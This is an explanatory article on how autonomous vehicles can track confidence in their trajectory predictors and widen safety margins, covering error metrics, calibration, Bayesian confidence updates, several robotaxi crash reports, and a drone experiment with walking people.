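# How an autonomous vehicle can track its confidence in a trajectory predictor and widen its safety margins when the predictor fails

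## What a trajectory predictor does and why its confidence must be checked while driving

An autonomous vehicle uses a trajectory predictor to forecast where the people and vehicles around it will go. The predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that takes in the recent motion of other road users and outputs their positions or actions over the next few seconds. The vehicle's planning software, or planner, uses these forecasts to choose a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of them. Predictors learn from recorded traffic and can fail when someone does something rare in the recordings; robotaxi companies have recalled software after crashes involving such failures. The vehicle can detect a failure by comparing the forecast with what its sensors soon show the road user actually did. From these comparisons it can keep a running estimate of how reliable the forecasts currently are,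 and widen its safety margin (the space or time it keeps between itself and where others might be) while that estimate is low.

### From sensors to a planned path

Perception software detects objects in data from cameras, lidar and sometimes radar, and tracking software joins the detections into a history for each object. The predictor extends these histories into the future, often using a detailed map, and the planner works out a path that a controller turns into steering and braking. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this division into modules back to the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a race for driverless vehicles. Developers now often train the modules together, and some use a single network that turns sensor data straight into driving commands. Such a network gives no explicit forecast of other road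 users to compare with what they then do, so confidence tracking needs a system that still outputs its predictions.

Errors also carry over from one module to the next. If the tracker misplaces a cyclist by a metre, the forecast appears to be off by a metre, and a monitor that measures only the difference between the forecast and the tracked position cannot identify which module caused the error.

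The prediction horizon is how far ahead the predictor forecasts, often three to eight seconds. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard collection of recorded traffic, predictors receive one second of past motion and must forecast up to eight seconds ahead (*RetroMotion*, 2025). One second of past motion is seldom enough to tell what a driver intends. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for predictors that output several plausible paths instead of one. The model in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), for instance, outputs six on the Argoverse 2 benchmark. Such predictors usually attach a probability to each path, such as 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 for turning right.

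Other predictors output a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for each future moment. Its mean is the best guess, and its covariance describes how far and in which directions the true value may differ from that guess. The Gaussian may cover positions or actions, such as acceleration and steering rate, from which the vehicle computes positions. A single Gaussian per moment works poorly at a fork in the road, because its mean can fall halfway between going straight and turning.

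### Measuring the error

The prediction error is the gap between a forecast and what the road user then did. Researchers mostly report it in two ways. For forecast positions $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_T$ and true positions $p_1,\dots,p_T$, the average displacement error and the final displacement error are

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert .$$

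If a three-second forecast is off by 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2, 3 and 5 metres at half-second intervals, its average displacement error (ADE) is 2 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 5 metres. When a predictor offers several paths, benchmarks often score only the one that came closest to the actual path (minADE and minFDE). These scores are generous because a planner has to act before anyone knows which path will be closest.

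A low average displacement error (ADE) is a poor guide to how well a vehicle will drive. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran predictors with a planner in 9,059 scenarios taken from real traffic. They scored driving performance by collisions, comfort and travel time, and found it only weakly related to ADE. ADE doesn't measure the spread of the forecast, which a planner uses to decide how much room to leave.

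### When the reported spread is wrong

A predictor is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match how often the predicted events happen. A prediction region is an area around the forecast meant to contain the true position with a chosen frequency. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the regions of one, two and three standard deviations should contain about 39, 86 and 99 percent of true positions. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) measured the share these regions actually contained for several predictors of pedestrian motion. The table gives their results for one of these predictors, Social-LSTM, first with the usual training and then with their own training objective, which directly rewards calibration. The two larger regions fell furthest short of their ideal shares on ETH, one of the four sets of recordings.

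| Region | Ideal share | Usual training, ETH | Usual training, average | Calibrated training, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

On average, the ordinary predictor is underconfident near the centre of its predicted distribution and overconfident further out. Overconfidence is the dangerous error because a planner may treat the three-standard-deviation region as nearly certain to contain the pedestrian. One pedestrian in a hundred should fall outside that region, but in the ETH recordings eighteen in a hundred do.

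The usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood, has one term that favours a small spread and another that penalises errors measured in units of that spread. With unlimited data, balancing the two terms would make the predicted spread match the actual errors. But a network trained on limited data can fit its training examples closely and learn a spread that is too small for the larger errors it makes on new examples.

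Better calibration often helped the planner, but not always. For one predictor on the ETH scenes, the new objective nearly tripled the ADE, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from 20 to 9 percent of runs. There were only 44 runs, so the drop was about five collisions, and the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. On another set of scenes, three of the four retrained predictors did slightly worse than before.

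Permanently widening every forecast can prevent some failures, but it can also slow trips. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports a test of this with a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. With narrow forecasts in the densest crowd, the planner computed an average collision risk of 0.09 percent, but the robot was within collision distance 4.8 percent of the time. Widening the forecasts raised the share of successful runs from 88 to 95 percent and lengthened the average trip from 47 to 57 seconds. In a less dense crowd, the same change added 16 seconds.

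Serfling and colleagues then widened the robot's estimate of its own position as well, and success fell to 67 percent while the robot sped up. They attribute this to probability dilution. When a planner compares the collision probability at each place with a fixed limit, enough spreading makes every local probability small. Their figures suggest that the position estimate caused most of the drop, since widening it alone had cut success from 88 to 47 percent. Still, extra uncertainty makes a vehicle more careful only if the planner responds to it correctly.

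### Reported uncertainty and model confidence

Suppose a car is parked at the right-hand edge of the road. Almost every parked car in the training data stays put for the next few seconds or creeps forward, so the predictor outputs a tight Gaussian centred on the car's current position, with a standard deviation of, say, half a metre. The driver then starts a U-turn to the left and within three seconds is four metres, or eight standard deviations, from the forecast position. Under the predicted Gaussian, an error that large has a probability of about one in eighty trillion.

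The sensible reading is that the Gaussian does not apply to this driver. The predictor's reported uncertainty covers the variation it has learned to associate with a scene, here the small movements of parked cars. It does not cover the chance that the scene is of a different sort. Model confidence is a separate number, which the vehicle updates while driving, for how far the predictor's forecasts should be trusted now. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used the term for a robot's trust in its model of a walking person. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to a neural predictor, and one of their test cases is a U-turn from rest much like this one. In their version the predictor outputs a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$,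 the vehicle keeps a confidence $\beta$ between some small positive value and 1, and it plans with

$$\mathcal N\!\left(\mu,\ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\right).$$

At $\beta=1$ the predictor's forecast is unchanged. At $\beta=1/9$ every standard deviation is three times as large, and the mean stays the same. The wider forecast allows for more possibilities, but it still doesn't identify the U-turn that is under way.

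Calibrating the predictor properly before it goes on the road does not remove the need for this second number, because calibration is an average over some body of data. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tested a predictor on places left out of its training. Even with the improved objective, its calibration error (the average gap between ideal and actual shares, over 100 region sizes) rose from 0.056 on familiar places to 0.152 on new ones. The ordinary version had scored 0.109 on familiar places, so the change of scene raised the error by more than the improved objective had lowered it. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with current systems often overstating uncertainty in familiar situations and understating it in novel ones.

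### Slow alarms and false alarms

The designer of such a monitor has to decide what evidence should change the confidence estimate, how fast the estimate should fall and recover, and what the planner should do while it is low.

How quickly a vehicle can detect a failing predictor depends on what it scores. It must wait three seconds to score a forecast for three seconds ahead. To react sooner, it has to score the first step of each forecast or the road user's current action. These are the easiest things to predict, so a predictor that is wrong about the manoeuvre as a whole may appear accurate for a while.

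Detection delay is the time between the moment a predictor starts to fail and the moment the monitor reacts. At 21 metres per second (about 76 km/h), a vehicle travels 10.5 metres during each half second of delay, and 42 metres in two seconds. A false alarm is a loss of confidence when the predictor is working normally. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) measures false alarms by the mean time to false alarm; the false alarm rate is one divided by that time. A monitor that reacts to weaker evidence has a shorter delay but more false alarms.

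Some arithmetic shows how steep the trade can be. Let a vehicle check one pedestrian twice a second and raise an alarm whenever the pedestrian is outside the three-standard-deviation region. A calibrated predictor misses 1.1 percent of the time, so a false alarm comes about every 45 seconds, which is unusable. If the monitor waits for two misses in a row, the average gap grows to 68 minutes, at a price of half a second, or 10.5 metres. But if the region really holds 89 percent, as it did on average for Social-LSTM, the gaps shrink to about 5 seconds and 50 seconds. A threshold taken from the predictor's stated uncertainty inherits whatever is wrong with that uncertainty. (The sums treat successive misses as independent. Real ones tend to come in runs, which makes two in a row more common.)

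### Bayes' rule in odds form

Counting misses ignores how large they were. Bayes' rule uses the size. Take two hypotheses about the predictor: it is working normally, or it is failing. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of normal working. After an error $e$,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p(e\mid\text{failing})}{p(e\mid\text{normal})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Nakamura and Bansal use this same method to update their belief, which is the probability distribution over possible values of model confidence. They allow two values, high and low, and give each a starting probability of 50 percent, so the starting odds are 1.

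In this example, the error $e$ is measured along one direction in units of the predictor's own standard deviation. Errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the predictor works normally and 3 when it fails ($\beta=1/9$). The likelihood ratio of failure to normal working is then $\tfrac13 \exp(4e^2/9)$. An error of 3 multiplies the odds of failure by 18, which raises the probability of failure from 50 to 95 percent in one step. An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 0.37, and an error of about 1.6 leaves them unchanged.

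A large error can multiply the odds that the predictor is unreliable by any amount, but even a perfect forecast can only divide them by three. Starting from even odds, confidence therefore falls faster than it returns, without any rule added to make it do so.

### The reference error run

The reference error run is a made-up series of errors for comparing update rules by hand. It has one error every half second, in units of the predictor's own standard deviation: thirty errors of 0.5, then six of 3, then thirty of 0.5. That is fifteen seconds of good forecasts, three seconds of failure and another fifteen seconds of good forecasts. A vehicle moving at 21 metres per second travels 63 metres during the failure. Real errors vary from step to step, and real failures rarely start and stop so cleanly.

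Plain Bayes' rule responds too slowly in this example. The thirty small errors reduce the odds of failure from 1 to about one in seven trillion. The six large errors then multiply the odds by about 36 million, which only raises them to one in 200,000, so the vehicle would remain confident in the predictor throughout the failure. Failure would become the more likely hypothesis only after eleven errors of 3 in a row, which would take 5.5 seconds, or about 115 metres of driving. The long run of small errors causes this delay, so Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities between observations, which makes old evidence count for less.

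## Robotaxi crashes blamed on wrong predictions

A confidence monitor can help prevent a crash only if the forecast is visibly wrong for long enough for the vehicle to detect the failure and slow down. Official reports on five crashes between 2018 and 2025 give some idea of how much time vehicles have on real roads.

The evidence is best for the earliest crash, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, obtained the vehicle's recorded data. For the other crashes, the main sources are recall reports that the companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These reports are a few pages long and give few timings. A robotaxi recall often means that the company has already updated the software on its own fleet.

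### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The software's inability to predict the pedestrian's path was one of several causes, and NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of this and the software's other limitations.

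The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, explains how the forecast went wrong. The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". The label usually came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. To forecast a path, the software combined the goal with the object's past positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using those past positions.

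The label changed many times in Tempe. The table follows NTSB's reconstruction from the recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
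| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software relabeled the woman, it treated her as a new object with no history and usually forecast that she would stand still. When it kept a vehicle or bicycle label a little longer, it forecast that she would move along the left lane. Neither forecast had her crossing the road, though she was crossing it the whole time. The software could forecast a crossing from a person's measured speed only while it kept them labeled as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

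For about four seconds, the forecasts placed her outside the car's path or only partly in it. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have been 1.4 metres from the first stationary forecast within a second. Because of the last stationary forecast, the planner tried to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. It made that plan 1.5 seconds before impact, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

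Whether four seconds was enough depends on the brakes. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. From 20 metres per second (45 mph), a full stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her. Before that point, a monitor checking the forecasts twice a second would have had about six chances to detect that they were wrong.

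An alarm after that point would have been of little use to this planner. Uber's software treated any situation that needed harder braking as an emergency and held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In Tempe the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before. Even then the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision.

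The software would also have needed to keep its confidence value when an object's label changed. If it had stored the value with the object's history, each new label would have erased the evidence that earlier forecasts were wrong. A single value for the whole predictor, updated with plain Bayes' rule, would have fallen slowly after a long run of good forecasts, and the car had already been driving itself for 19 minutes. The vehicle would have needed to compare each forecast with any object that later appeared near the same place, regardless of its label.

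Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can increase, to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum braking, the higher jerk limit shortens the stopping distance from 42 to 32 metres, as much as detecting the failure half a second earlier would.

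Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the replay doesn't show how much the preserved history contributed.

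The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming perfect sensors. The car would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, so a strong response can make up for some of the delay in detecting a bad forecast.

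### Cruise and a San Francisco bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) reports that the car first detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.

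The bus's rear section was in plain view and slowing down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, injuring no one.

Cruise did not publish how long the bus's motion differed from the forecast. It reported that the bus slowed "within a few seconds" of the front section disappearing from view, but the mismatch began only after that interval, when the bus started to brake. Assuming the bus braked at 1.5 m/s², it would have been about 0.75 metres behind its forecast position after one second and 3 metres behind after two. A monitor might have caught this in time if the car was still far enough back, but Cruise did not give the distance.

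The monitor would also have had to score the forecast for the rear section. The front section was hidden, so the monitor could not have checked the forecast for it against its actual movement, and the confidence value for that forecast would not have changed.

Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", but a rare combination of viewing angle and timing exposed an error in the software. A monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes might detect a case like this one, which a monitor that checks only for strange behaviour by other road users could miss.

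Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a software release on 12 January. It updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and reported that its tests showed the problem would not recur.

### Waymo and a towed pickup, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. The first robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left side, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later the second robotaxi made contact with the pickup too. Neither robotaxi was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

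Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo did not publish the forecast. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, as vehicles normally do. A pickup travelling at 10 metres per second and angled at 15 degrees to its direction of travel would then be predicted to move 1.3 metres sideways in the next half second. The real pickup kept going straight, so the same error would have recurred at every check.

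A running confidence value looks most promising for this crash. Waymo described the contacts as same-direction, with low relative speeds. At 2 metres per second, for example, a car takes 15 seconds to close a 30-metre gap, though Waymo gave neither the gap nor the speed. The pickup also stayed at its odd angle throughout, so the predictor didn't have to account for a sudden manoeuvre. Because the cars were closing slowly, light braking would probably have been enough to prevent the crash.

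Even if the first car had lowered its confidence in its forecasts for this pickup, the second car to hit it would have started without that evidence. When each vehicle keeps its own confidence value, every vehicle that meets the same hazard has to learn that value again. Sharing it across the fleet could avoid this, but the cars would need a way to establish that they had detected the same truck.

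Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The recall, filed in February, covered 444 vehicles.

### Zoox in Las Vegas, April 2025

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that can occur when the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph and another vehicle edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road, then stops. The robotaxi may then make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle will continue into its lane.

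Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, gave Zoox's account of the manoeuvre. The robotaxi predicted that the car would drive on, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it.

The robotaxi reacted to a possible conflict, but its reaction relied on the forecast. Steering right makes sense if the other car is about to leave that space. A forecast wide enough to include both crossing and stopping would have made steering right look riskier, and might have favoured braking in the lane. A low confidence value is meant to produce this kind of change, but it would have had to do so before the robotaxi committed to moving right.

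It is unclear whether there was time for that, because Zoox's descriptions of the other car's approach differ. The recall report says the car encroached "incrementally", and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), a letter acknowledging the recall, also describes a slow approach. But Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* quotes a statement on Zoox's website that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. If the car crept forward, the predictor could have repeatedly forecast, wrongly, that it was about to pull out, and a monitor could have counted those failures. If it approached quickly and then stopped, the forecast may have looked right until it braked. At 40 mph a vehicle covers 18 metres each second and needs about 23 metres to stop at 7 m/s², even if full braking begins at once.

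The word "confident" in the recall report most likely refers to the predictor's own output, which is separate from model confidence. Zoox could have corrected that output by retraining the predictor to be less certain about cars in driveways, but it described the remedy only as a software update that addressed the issue.

Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, after simulations indicated that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. The recall covered 270 vehicles, and Zoox had updated every affected one by 17 April. Zoox temporarily limited where the cars could drive because it had stopped trusting the predictor, but people made that decision, days after the failure.

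### Crashes and recalls in 2026

The robotaxi recalls reported in 2026 mostly concern faults other than wrong predictions. Zoox recalled its vehicles after one drove into a smoke-covered emergency scene (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). Waymo recalled its robotaxis after some drove past signs for closed ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Comparing other road users' predicted movements with their actual ones would not have helped in either case.

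A recall by Avride, another robotaxi developer, comes closer to a prediction failure, but the recall record does not attribute the fault to prediction. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in a registry of such incidents, lists 16 crashes that NHTSA identified. Avride's cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles. In August 2026 the company recalled 223 vehicles because the software might change lanes or merge without yielding. A bad forecast could cause that behaviour, but so could a planner that accepts gaps that are too small, so the case cannot count as a prediction failure.

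In a September 2026 crash in Los Angeles, the mismatch between predicted and actual motion probably appeared too late for the robotaxi to avoid the collision. According to Waymo's description, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an SUV travelling fast in the opposite direction entered an intersection, crossed three lanes of traffic and came head-on towards the robotaxi. The robotaxi began to slow, but the SUV hit it and pushed it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries.

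Waymo didn't report what the robotaxi had forecast or give any timings, but there would have been little time to detect a failed forecast. At 60 mph the SUV would cover 30 metres in 1.1 seconds, enough for two checks at half-second intervals. The robotaxi had also already begun to respond, and slowing down does little to avoid a vehicle coming straight at it. Protection against such a driver has to come from the margin an autonomous vehicle keeps before anything goes wrong, which a confidence value can't provide if it falls only after a forecast has failed.

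### What recall reports can and cannot show

Neither the companies nor the NTSB state whether any of these vehicles kept a running confidence value. The crashes, most clearly the one in Tempe, show that forecasts on public roads can stay wrong for long enough to matter, but not that a monitor would have prevented any of the collisions. Testing that would require running a monitor on the logged forecasts and their reported uncertainty to see when it reacted.

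Recall reports contain no such logs. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, which both Cruise and Waymo marked "not reported", although each described the wrong prediction elsewhere on the form. A company's statement that it has fixed a fault is also its own judgement. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a recent dispute over such a statement. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because its robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it was fully in place. The companies' claims about repaired predictors rest on the same kind of evidence, although the school bus fault was not one of prediction.

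The reports also leave out uneventful drives, which determine how many false alarms a monitor would raise. By the time of the bus collision, Cruise's cars had driven more than a million miles without a human driver, and the same fault had caused no other collision. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a million miles takes about 67,000 hours. A monitor that raised one false alarm every 68 minutes, as in the earlier two-miss example, would have raised about 59,000 over that distance.

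Most of those would do little harm if the car slowed only slightly, but sudden braking is more dangerous. Shepardson also reported that NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024, after its vehicles braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions. Zoox recalled that software too.

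## A drone among walking people: the first Bayesian confidence estimate

The first Bayesian confidence estimate was for a small drone crossing a room while one person walks through it, an easier problem than driving on a city street. Fisac and colleagues gave the drone a planning speed of up to 0.25 metres per second. They assumed that the person walks at about 1 metre per second and does not react to the drone, so only the drone can act to avoid a collision. The drone's predictor is a short formula for how people choose where to walk. Later researchers applied the same idea to neural predictors and to drivers who respond to the vehicle, but the original version is simple enough to work through by hand.

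### From rationality to confidence

Economists and cognitive scientists often assume that people usually choose the best action open to them and sometimes choose a worse one. The Boltzmann model expresses this as a probability. It gives each action $u$ a score $Q$, which is higher for better actions, and then sets

$$P(u\mid x;\beta,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}} .$$

Here $x$ is the person's position, $g$ is their goal, and the sum runs over every action they could take. For the walking person, the score is minus the total distance to the goal if they begin with the step $u$:

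$$Q(x,u;g)=-\lVert u\rVert-\lVert x+u-g\rVert .$$

The traditional name for $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action. The score here is in metres, so at $\beta=10$ a step that makes the route 10 centimetres longer is about 2.7 times less probable than the best step. This $\beta$ is on a different scale from the one between 0 and 1 that Nakamura and Bansal use to widen a Gaussian.

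Fisac and colleagues kept the formula but reinterpreted the coefficient $\beta$ as model confidence. Suppose the person walks around spilled coffee that the drone has not detected. The detour is sensible, but the traditional reading would treat it as evidence that the person is irrational. Fisac and colleagues instead attribute the unexpected detour to the model's omission of the spill. Under their reading, $\beta$ can be high while the person walks straight to a known goal, fall near the spill and rise again afterwards.

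### What one step reveals

The drone keeps a belief $b(\beta)$ over possible values of the coefficient. It works out the person's latest step from two successive positions and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta,g)\,b_{\text{old}}(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta',g)\,b_{\text{old}}(\beta')} .$$

Updating a belief over every positive number would take too long in flight, so Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Five values were enough to improve on a fixed coefficient, according to Bajcsy's 2022 dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, which includes this research.

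In an example with only two values of $\beta$, 10 and 0.05, a person walks towards a distant goal in half-metre steps, each in one of eight evenly spaced directions. A step at an angle $\varphi$ from the direct line shortens the remaining distance by $0.5\cos\varphi$ metres, so its probability is proportional to $e^{0.5\beta\cos\varphi}$.

| Direction of the step | Probability at β = 10 | Probability at β = 0.05 | Value favoured |
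|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 0.677 | 0.128 | 10, by 5.3 to 1 |
| 45 degrees off (each side) | 0.157 | 0.127 | 10, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 90 degrees off (each side) | 0.0046 | 0.125 | 0.05, by 27 to 1 |
| 135 degrees off (each side) | 0.00013 | 0.123 | 0.05, by about 920 to 1 |
| Directly away | 0.00003 | 0.122 | 0.05, by about 4,000 to 1 |

If belief is split equally between the two values at the start, two direct steps raise the belief in the high value to 97 percent. A single step at right angles then lowers it to about 50 percent. As with the Gaussian errors, one step can count much more strongly against the high value than for it. The low value gives every direction a probability of about one in eight, so even a step that was certain under the high value would favour the high value by only about 8 to 1.

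The table also shows why $\beta$ needs more than two possible values. A step 45 degrees off the direct line slightly favours $\beta=10$, so a person who kept walking at that angle would gradually raise confidence in a model that is wrong about their direction. A middle value of $\beta=4$ fits this behaviour better, giving the diagonal step a probability of 0.23. If $\beta=4$ were included, diagonal walking would move the belief towards it and widen the forecast somewhat.

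### Letting old evidence fade

Bayes' rule alone has the weakness seen in the reference error run. After twenty direct steps, the person would have to take ten steps at right angles to bring the belief back to roughly even. At 1 metre per second, those ten steps take five seconds, all in a direction to which the forecast assigns almost no probability.

The remedy that Fisac and colleagues chose, letting the belief drift back between observations, is a smoothing step. Bajcsy gives it in this form:

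$$b_{\text{next}}(\beta)=(1-\epsilon)\,b_{\text{new}}(\beta)+\epsilon\,b_{\text{start}}(\beta) .$$

Between observations, the true coefficient changes with probability $\epsilon$ to a new value drawn from the starting belief.

With $\epsilon=0.05$ in the two-value example, the belief in the high value levels off at about 97 percent before each new observation, however long the person walks straight. One step at right angles then cuts it to 54 percent and another cuts it to 4 percent, so losing confidence takes one second instead of more than five. But the belief in the low value never disappears, so the forecast stays a little wider than necessary around someone who behaves predictably. A larger $\epsilon$ would speed up the response and widen the forecast further.

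### From belief to forecast

To forecast the person's position, the drone applies the Boltzmann formula repeatedly. It starts from the current position, spreads probability over the possible next positions, and spreads it again from each of those. It does this for every value of $\beta$ and averages the results, weighting each by its current belief in that value.

After two direct steps in the example (leaving out the smoothing), the forecast gives a 3 percent probability that the next step will be sideways or backwards. After one step at right angles, that probability is 31 percent. The drone then has to leave more room on every side of the person, although their destination is still unknown.

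A less obvious limitation of low confidence is that the forecast can underestimate how far a person will walk. At $\beta=0.05$, each step goes in a nearly random direction, independent of the last, so the steps mostly cancel out. After six steps, or three seconds, the forecast gives a probability of only about 0.2 percent to the person being more than 2.75 metres away. Someone walking straight towards a goal the drone doesn't know about would be 3 metres away, and people who depart from a model usually still walk in fairly straight lines.

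### The one percent rule

The planner must also allow for the drone straying from its path. Fisac and colleagues used FaSTrack, a planning method that calculates before the flight the farthest the drone can stray if disturbances such as wind stay within a stated limit. For this drone, the result is a box that moves along the planned path and always contains the drone.

At each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the probability of every position where the person could collide with a drone anywhere in the box. If the total exceeds 1 percent, it rejects that point and every path through it. The zone to avoid around the person is a square 30 centimetres wide, so if the box were 20 centimetres wide, the planner would add up the probability over a square 50 centimetres wide.

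This rule limits the risk at each moment, but the risk that matters is that of a collision at any time along the path:

$$P(\text{collision on the path})\ \ge\ \max_{\tau}\,P(\text{collision at time }\tau).$$

The planner uses the right-hand side as its estimate of the left. Suppose five of the person's possible routes would each meet the drone at a different moment, and each has a probability of 0.8 percent. The total risk is 4 percent, but the highest risk at any one moment is 0.8 percent, so the planner accepts the path.

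Treating each moment as an independent chance of collision would instead overestimate the risk. A risk of 0.8 percent at each of 100 moments would give a total risk of 55 percent, even if all 100 belonged to the same slow pass. Bajcsy points out that the total would approach certainty as the time steps became shorter. An exact answer requires the probability of every complete route the person could take, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

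Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but they argue that the drone replans constantly and can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises. This argument is reasonable while the person is some distance away, because each new position narrows the routes the person could take. It is weaker at close range, where a person walking at four times the drone's speed may leave it no way to escape.

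The tracking box partly offsets the optimism, since the drone will rarely be in the worst part of the box, but the 1 percent limit does not guarantee that at most one path in a hundred ends in a collision. The 2018 paper described the drone's paths as "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, added "to a good approximation".

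### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, for 48 walks in all. They replayed each walk alongside a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared the running confidence estimate with two fixed coefficients, 0.05 and 10, and measured the drone's travel time and its closest distance to the person.

In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included. All three versions performed similarly. The low fixed value did not slow the drone down, although Fisac and colleagues had expected it to.

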